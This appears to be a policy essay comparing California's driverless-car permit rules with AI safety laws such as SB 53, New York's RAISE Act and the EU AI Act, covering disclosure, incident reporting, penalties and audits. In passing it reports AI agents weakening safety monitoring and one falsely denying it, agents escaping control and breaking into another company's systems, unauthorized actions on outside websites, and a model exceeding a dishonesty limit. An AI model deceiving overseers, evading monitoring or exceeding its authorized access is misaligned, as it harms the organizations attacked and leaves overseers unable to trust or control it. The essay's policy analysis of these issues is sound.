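### When regulators acted on what companies told them

California's permit rules predate its safety case requirement, and in several cases a company has faced consequences under them for its statements. When the DMV suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, it cited the rule against misrepresenting safety information as one of its grounds. The 2026 regulations keep that rule.

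In May 2022 the DMV revoked Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers because the company had failed to monitor those drivers' records. Officials found the problem while reviewing Pony.ai's application to renew the permit. The DMV holds California driving records itself, so it could check Pony.ai's monitoring against information the company did not control, without needing to understand the company's software.

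California also restricts what companies may tell customers. In December 2025 the DMV found that Tesla had marketed its driver-assistance features deceptively, and gave the company time to change its wording before suspending its dealer license. Anyone could learn from Tesla's own instructions that its cars still needed an attentive driver.

In all three cases, officials had a video, driving records or an owner's manual to compare with the company's account. None of the cases depended on an engineer's ability to find a flaw in a safety argument, as the new rules do. Officials may find such flaws in private. The DMV can send an application back for correction, and a company that fixes the problem or gives up may never appear in a public record. Pennsylvania's reviews of safety plans suggest that officials often raise such questions when they read the documents before deciding.

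### Paper safety cases and dependent assessors

A safety case can become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. It also found that the people who prepared it had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise because they assumed the Nimrod, which had been flying for more than 30 years, was "safe anyway". The review also criticized QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice.

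A robotaxi company with a few million uneventful miles could fall into the same habit. San Francisco's transport agency raised this worry in its comments on California's draft rules (SFMTA, 2025). The rules call for a description of how driverless cars interact with police and firefighters, and the agency was confident that every applicant would claim its system did so safely and legally. But the agency's own traffic officers reported cars driving around them as they tried to close a road. Police had resorted to stopping a motorcycle in front of each driverless car to hold it still during official motorcades.

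Companies must certify that emergency workers can reach their remote staff within 30 seconds. The city proposed that they also report each month how many calls met that limit, but the adopted rule for commercial services requires the certification and not the figures. A fire department could time its own calls, which would probably give it more information about this claim than the DMV will get from the safety case.

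Assessors may also depend on the companies they assess. In Europe the manufacturer normally pays the technical service that assesses its vehicles. Volkswagen's diesel cars received type approval under this system even though their software cut emissions properly only during tests. American researchers helped expose this by measuring exhaust on the road. The EU then tightened its approval law and gave the Commission its power to impose fines. Driving software could also behave better on a familiar test track than in traffic, without any intent to cheat, so approvals need to be checked against how the software behaves on the road.

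In California, the DMV chooses any outside experts, which should make them less beholden to the applicant. But SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, complained that the department had not published criteria for selecting them. Companies reasonably want to know that a reviewer is competent and does not work for a competitor, and the public has just as much interest in knowing that the reviewer does not hope to work for the applicant.

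### What stays between the company and the regulator

The new rules mostly make safety claims easier for officials to check. The public may learn no more than before, and Waymo's 2022 dispute with the DMV shows why. According to The Verge Today, someone filed a public records request for Waymo's permit application, and the DMV let the company black out parts of it. When the requester objected, the DMV advised Waymo to go to court if it wanted to keep those parts secret. Waymo sued and won a preliminary injunction.

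The information Waymo sued to withhold included how it handled certain emergencies, according to Automotive Fleet's *Waymo Sues California DMV to Withhold Driverless Crash Data from Public* (2022). Waymo's public safety report is vague about what the car does after a fault, so officials had read a fuller account of the company's emergency procedures than the public could.

Waymo argued that regulators would discourage companies from developing the technology if they gave away the companies' trade secrets. Secrecy may also make a company more candid with officials. But the public then has to trust the regulator's judgment without seeing what it is based on. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records this concern from the AAA motoring clubs about an earlier set of rules. The clubs found it unclear what data or criteria the department used to decide on permits, and asked it to consider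 how to explain its decisions to the public.

California has also stopped requiring disengagement reports, which the DMV no longer regards as the most meaningful measure of safety. A test driver's takeover now counts only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. This is a better measure in principle, but the company decides whether a malfunction was the reason for the takeover.

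Some of the new requirements help outsiders. Companies with commercial permits must report their mileage to the DMV every quarter, which NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require. San Francisco asked for mileage by county and large city, because a statewide total mixes the city's crowded streets with much easier driving elsewhere. The adopted rule requires mileage for each vehicle but not by location.

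Before a company starts a commercial service, it must also send local authorities a list of every public road its vehicles will use, with the starting date and the days and hours of operation. A parking officer can check that list on the street without access to the company's software or safety case.

The DMV could give everyone else something similar by publishing the summaries of companies' safety cases with trade secrets removed. Companies must already include a summary of at least two pages, covering contents and conclusion, in each plan or report they submit for a commercial permit. Readers could compare the published summary with the company's VSSA and ask about anything that appears in only one of them.

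## AI laws that make published frameworks binding

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's new rules for driverless cars are much stricter. A robotaxi company has to explain its safety case to officials and get a permit before it can run a commercial service, whereas an AI company can release a model the day it publishes its safety report, without any official having to read the report first.

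California nearly adopted a stricter law, SB 1047. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, SB 1047 was aimed at models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee their development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that regulation should rest on evidence of how AI systems were developing. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, is largely a way of collecting such evidence.

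The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Outsiders can often look up a company's revenue, but they can't measure how much computing went into a model. The law requires California's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year and to aim for ones outsiders can verify.

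The law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A company can leave lesser harms out of its framework without breaking the law.

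### Publishing a framework and following it

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include its thresholds for identifying dangerous abilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally.

Before these laws, readers could compare a company's framework with its conduct, as AI Lab Watch did with xAI in 2025, but they could only embarrass the company if the two didn't match. Now a mismatch can be evidence of a violation. Readers can also check whether the framework covers all ten required subjects.

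Published frameworks will often cover a subject in name only, because the law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each one. A company that wrote "we consult outside experts when we judge it useful" could argue that it had covered third-party assessment. The law also gives the public no way to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, since the company runs the tests and keeps the results.

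A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. NHTSA has never asked companies with a VSSA to do anything similar. Anyone with an old copy of an AI company's framework can now compare it with the current one and check whether the company has justified any material changes.

The 30-day deadline means a published policy can be out of date. A company could loosen a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the change on 31 March. For three weeks, readers would be comparing the model with a policy that no longer applied. The company is also the first to judge whether a change is material, and the law does not require its justification to be good.

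### Reporting on each new model

Every covered developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report needs only a release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, restrictions on its use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report.

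The duty to publish a report when releasing a model gives outsiders more to check than any other duty in the law. If a company promises in its framework to assess cyberattacks and its report gives no result, outsiders can see the omission on release day. Outside testers can also contradict a company that exaggerates their role. Before 2026, a company could release a model without a system card and break only a voluntary promise.

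But the law requires only summaries, so a company can report that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and found the risk acceptable, without publishing the questions, the number of attempts or the score. The company also doesn't have to publish a report on a model it keeps in-house, because the duty begins when it makes the model available to others.

### What only the state receives

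Large developers send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models in internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the office. California officials can therefore learn something about models the public has never heard of.

The public learns nothing directly from these summaries, which are exempt from the state's Public Records Act. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may see them. Legislators justified the secrecy by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair reason to withhold an account of how a model might get around its monitoring, but the state could safely publish the names of companies that have filed on time.

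Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are also exempt from public-records requests.

Three of the four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which is why the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the law. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's October disclosure, in which agents weakened its safety monitoring and one of them falsely denied it, comes close to that description. The episode qualifies only if it showed such an increase in risk. If OpenAI did report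 it to the state, the public has no right to see the report.

Members of the public can also file incident reports, so a company like Hugging Face could report finding someone else's AI in its systems. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public.

From 1 January 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymized totals. If the first report shows no critical incidents for 2026, a year in which AI agents repeatedly broke into other organizations' systems, that total alone will give legislators good evidence that the definition of a critical incident is too narrow.

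Employees are the other possible source of inside evidence. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. An employee could reveal that a company skipped a test it claimed to have done, which someone reading the system card would probably never discover. These reports are also confidential, but the Attorney General must begin publishing anonymized information about them in 2027.

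### False statements and redactions

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their framework. The law does not limit these bans to formal documents, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could count. Vehicle companies face no comparable rule written for their VSSAs.

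The word "misleading" matters because a company can deceive readers without writing anything false. For example, a company could truthfully announce that an outside laboratory tested its model and found no serious danger, but omit that the laboratory had access for only one afternoon. A member of the public can now report such a statement to the Attorney General, although proving the case would usually require internal records. The company has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

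Companies may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, and investigators can ask for it later. However, no official has to approve the redactions, and the rule does not help with details that the company never wrote down, such as specific numbers.

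### The penalty and the first lawsuits

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Developers count as large only if they take in more than $500 million a year, so $1 million is less than 18 hours of revenue for any of them. The total could rise if a court found many violations, but the law does not specify whether a missing risk assessment counts once per model, per day or per document. By contrast, NHTSA's penalties for late or false crash reports accrue daily.

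Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. No such suit was publicly known by early December 2026, even though watchdogs had accused OpenAI of several breaches.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, and these older laws don't require a death or a billion dollars in damage. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under it.

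The state's case is partly about what OpenAI told the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If the court accepts this theory, a company's safety assurances could be enforceable in California under ordinary consumer law, even if no AI statute covers them.

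The complaint also suggests how much the public had not been told. By 20 October OpenAI had publicly described 21 cases of its agents misbehaving. California's Attorney General says the company has since admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may be based on different definitions, but the larger one emerged only through an official investigation, which included a subpoena he announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation* (2026). The state complains that it still hasn't received details of all the incidents.

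OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He is right that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI, since Anthropic's models also took unauthorized actions on outside websites. His reply is a weaker answer to the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

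Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The nonprofits can't enforce SB 53, so the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the general statute. Under that statute, private plaintiffs normally have to show they lost money or property, which may be difficult here.

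### New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53 has inspired similar legal frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A company can probably write one safety framework for all three states, so if one state demanded more detail than the others, readers everywhere would benefit.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but has some stronger provisions. Companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days from discovery in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish annual reports. The department is used to supervising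 companies, whereas California's regulator, the Office of Emergency Services, mainly deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires.

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognized way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

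Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They also send a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. The public may get only summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. European officials can therefore read much more than California officials are entitled to, but the public may learn more from the documents that California requires.

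The Code is also stricter about what a framework must contain. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also define measurable risk tiers for each. OpenAI adopted the same four categories, each with risk tiers, in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. Signatories must make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one was hurt.

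| | Public access | Required content | Outside audit | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework and model reports, with redactions; internal-use and incident reports are confidential | Ten subjects; the company sets its own thresholds | Not required; the company describes how it uses third parties | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Framework, with redactions; annual reports from the state office | Similar to California's | Not required | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
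| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Measurable risk tiers for four named risks | Independent evaluation of models, with exceptions | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's November 2026 proposals | Not settled | Baseline standards set by the state | Required from training through deployment | Emergency shutdown orders; penalties not settled |

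For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so companies have little evidence of how it will use them.

### Why vague wording is safer

Making published frameworks binding gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits in its framework not to release a model that answers more than 5 percent of restricted questions about biological weapons, while another commits to release a model only after determining that the biological risk is acceptable. Both then release a model that answers 7 percent. The first developer has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million. The second has probably complied, although its model is just as dangerous and readers learn less from its framework.

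The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to treat the framework as a "living governance document" and align it with established standards. This is sensible for a fast-changing technology, but nothing in SB 53's list of ten subjects would clearly forbid a cautious lawyer from going further and replacing every figure in the framework with "as appropriate".

xAI's frameworks allow a rough test, since the company issued one edition before the law, one to comply with it and one after it had been in force for six months. Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the dishonesty limit in the August 2025 edition at no legal cost. xAI kept that limit in the December edition, so from 1 January a repeat of the release could have brought a penalty. The June 2026 edition has no numerical limits, and a repeat would no longer contradict it.

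Removing the limits is what one would expect from xAI if liability encourages vagueness, but the timing fits other explanations. Critics had called xAI's thresholds nearly meaningless, and the company may have concluded that they measured the wrong thing. If xAI had acted only because of the law, it would have had more reason to remove the dishonesty limit in December, just before it became enforceable. Removing the limits was surely a material change, so xAI had to publish a justification within 30 days, which it would not have had to do in 2025.

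The wider record is also mixed. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, and competition explains that at least as well as the prospect of the law does. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause a few weeks after the law took effect, but its policy still contains quite specific conditions, such as one about replacing all its researchers at no more than five times the cost. Companies have some reasons to be specific, including customers who want to know what they are buying and employees who care about safety.

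Companies may also worry that candor will be used against them in court. The nonprofits' complaint relies heavily on warnings by AI executives and on Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which told investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover. Such filings are often padded with general warnings, but investors can sue if a registration statement omits a material risk, so securities law encourages candor where SB 53 discourages it. Under SB 53, a company's silence creates legal risk only if the law required the information or its absence makes another statement misleading.

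California could reduce the problem by requiring companies to name, for each threshold, a test and the result that would count as crossing it. Companies would still choose the tests and could pick easy ones, as xAI arguably did, but readers could at least see how easy they were.

### California's moves in autumn 2026

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request may be sincere, but it also suits OpenAI. A rule that binds every developer reduces the competitive disadvantage of being careful, and OpenAI can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than most of its rivals.

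In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations that can assess AI models for risk. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a framework for organizations that "can assess" AI systems. This is more cautious than the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, which suggests that audits are now compulsory. The laws help create a profession of auditors whom the public can look up, but the state treated mandatory testing of frontier models as a further step.

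A week after signing, Newsom ordered agencies to put the two laws into effect faster and convened experts to propose changes to the state's AI safety laws. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cited AI agents that had defeated their companies' security protocols and people's apparent attempts to use AI to create bioweapons.

The resulting report, published on 18 November, would change the basis of SB 53. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes its main proposals:

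- the state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards;
- companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies would report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for containing or shutting down their models; and
- the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

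State-set standards would address the vagueness problem, because a company could no longer lower its legal duty by rewriting its framework. Testing during development would also cover the stage at which OpenAI's models escaped. These are recommendations, however, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature would have to act on them. Congress could also override the state, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

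The Carnegie report, published eight days earlier, defends the approach the state now proposes to go beyond. It calls the approach "trust but verify" and traces it to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned. The companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Disclosure lets them collect evidence before deciding.

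This is a good case for SB 53 as a first law, but the law relies much more on trust than on verification. It lets the Attorney General punish false statements but does not require any agency to check routinely whether statements are true. The Carnegie report partly concedes this by recommending a stronger system of evaluation and better information about serious incidents, and it agrees that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter". The remaining disagreement with the state's November proposals is largely about how soon public rules should replace company-written ones.

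### The case against mandatory audits

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but lawmakers are still learning what auditing involves, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). There are several serious arguments against making audits mandatory now.

One problem with auditing these frameworks is that auditors have no settled standard to apply. An accountant can check whether a company's books follow accounting rules, but nobody has agreed on how much testing shows that a model can't help build a biological weapon. An auditor might only confirm that the company followed its own procedures, and the public might read the certificate as proof that the model is safe. NHTSA made a similar argument about self-driving companies' voluntary safety self-assessments (VSSAs). Some useful checks need no such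 standard, though. An auditor could check whether a company ran every test in its framework, whether the published scores match the original results, and how many incidents appear in its logs. Those checks would have been useful in OpenAI's case, where the Attorney General is still asking for a full account.

A shortage of qualified people is harder to get around. Much of the expertise is inside the companies that need auditing, and people move in and out of them. The Carnegie report discloses that, since finishing their work on it, one writer has joined the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that their work was biased, but they do show how few people a regulator could hire who have never worked for an AI company and don't expect to. If the law required audits of every major release next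 year, companies might compete for a handful of auditors, who would have strong reason to keep their clients happy.

Auditors paid by the AI companies they examine have a conflict of interest, as do the testing organizations that carmakers pay in Europe. AB 1405's independence standards may help. The state could also choose the auditor and charge the company for the audit, which would give the company less control over who examines it.

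Companies also object to audits on security grounds, and they are partly right. A thorough auditor would need a version of the model without its safeguards, along with details of how the company protects the weights. Each additional person with that access adds to the risk of a leak. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested OpenAI's models without their cyber safeguards, so a government body with secure facilities can manage this risk, but a small private firm may find it harder.

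OpenAI made three major releases between June and September 2026. A three-month audit of each model would either delay its release until competitors had overtaken it or finish after the public had moved on to the next one. Continuous checks on a company's testing and containment would suit this pace better than a separate certificate for every model, and they would also cover models the company never releases.
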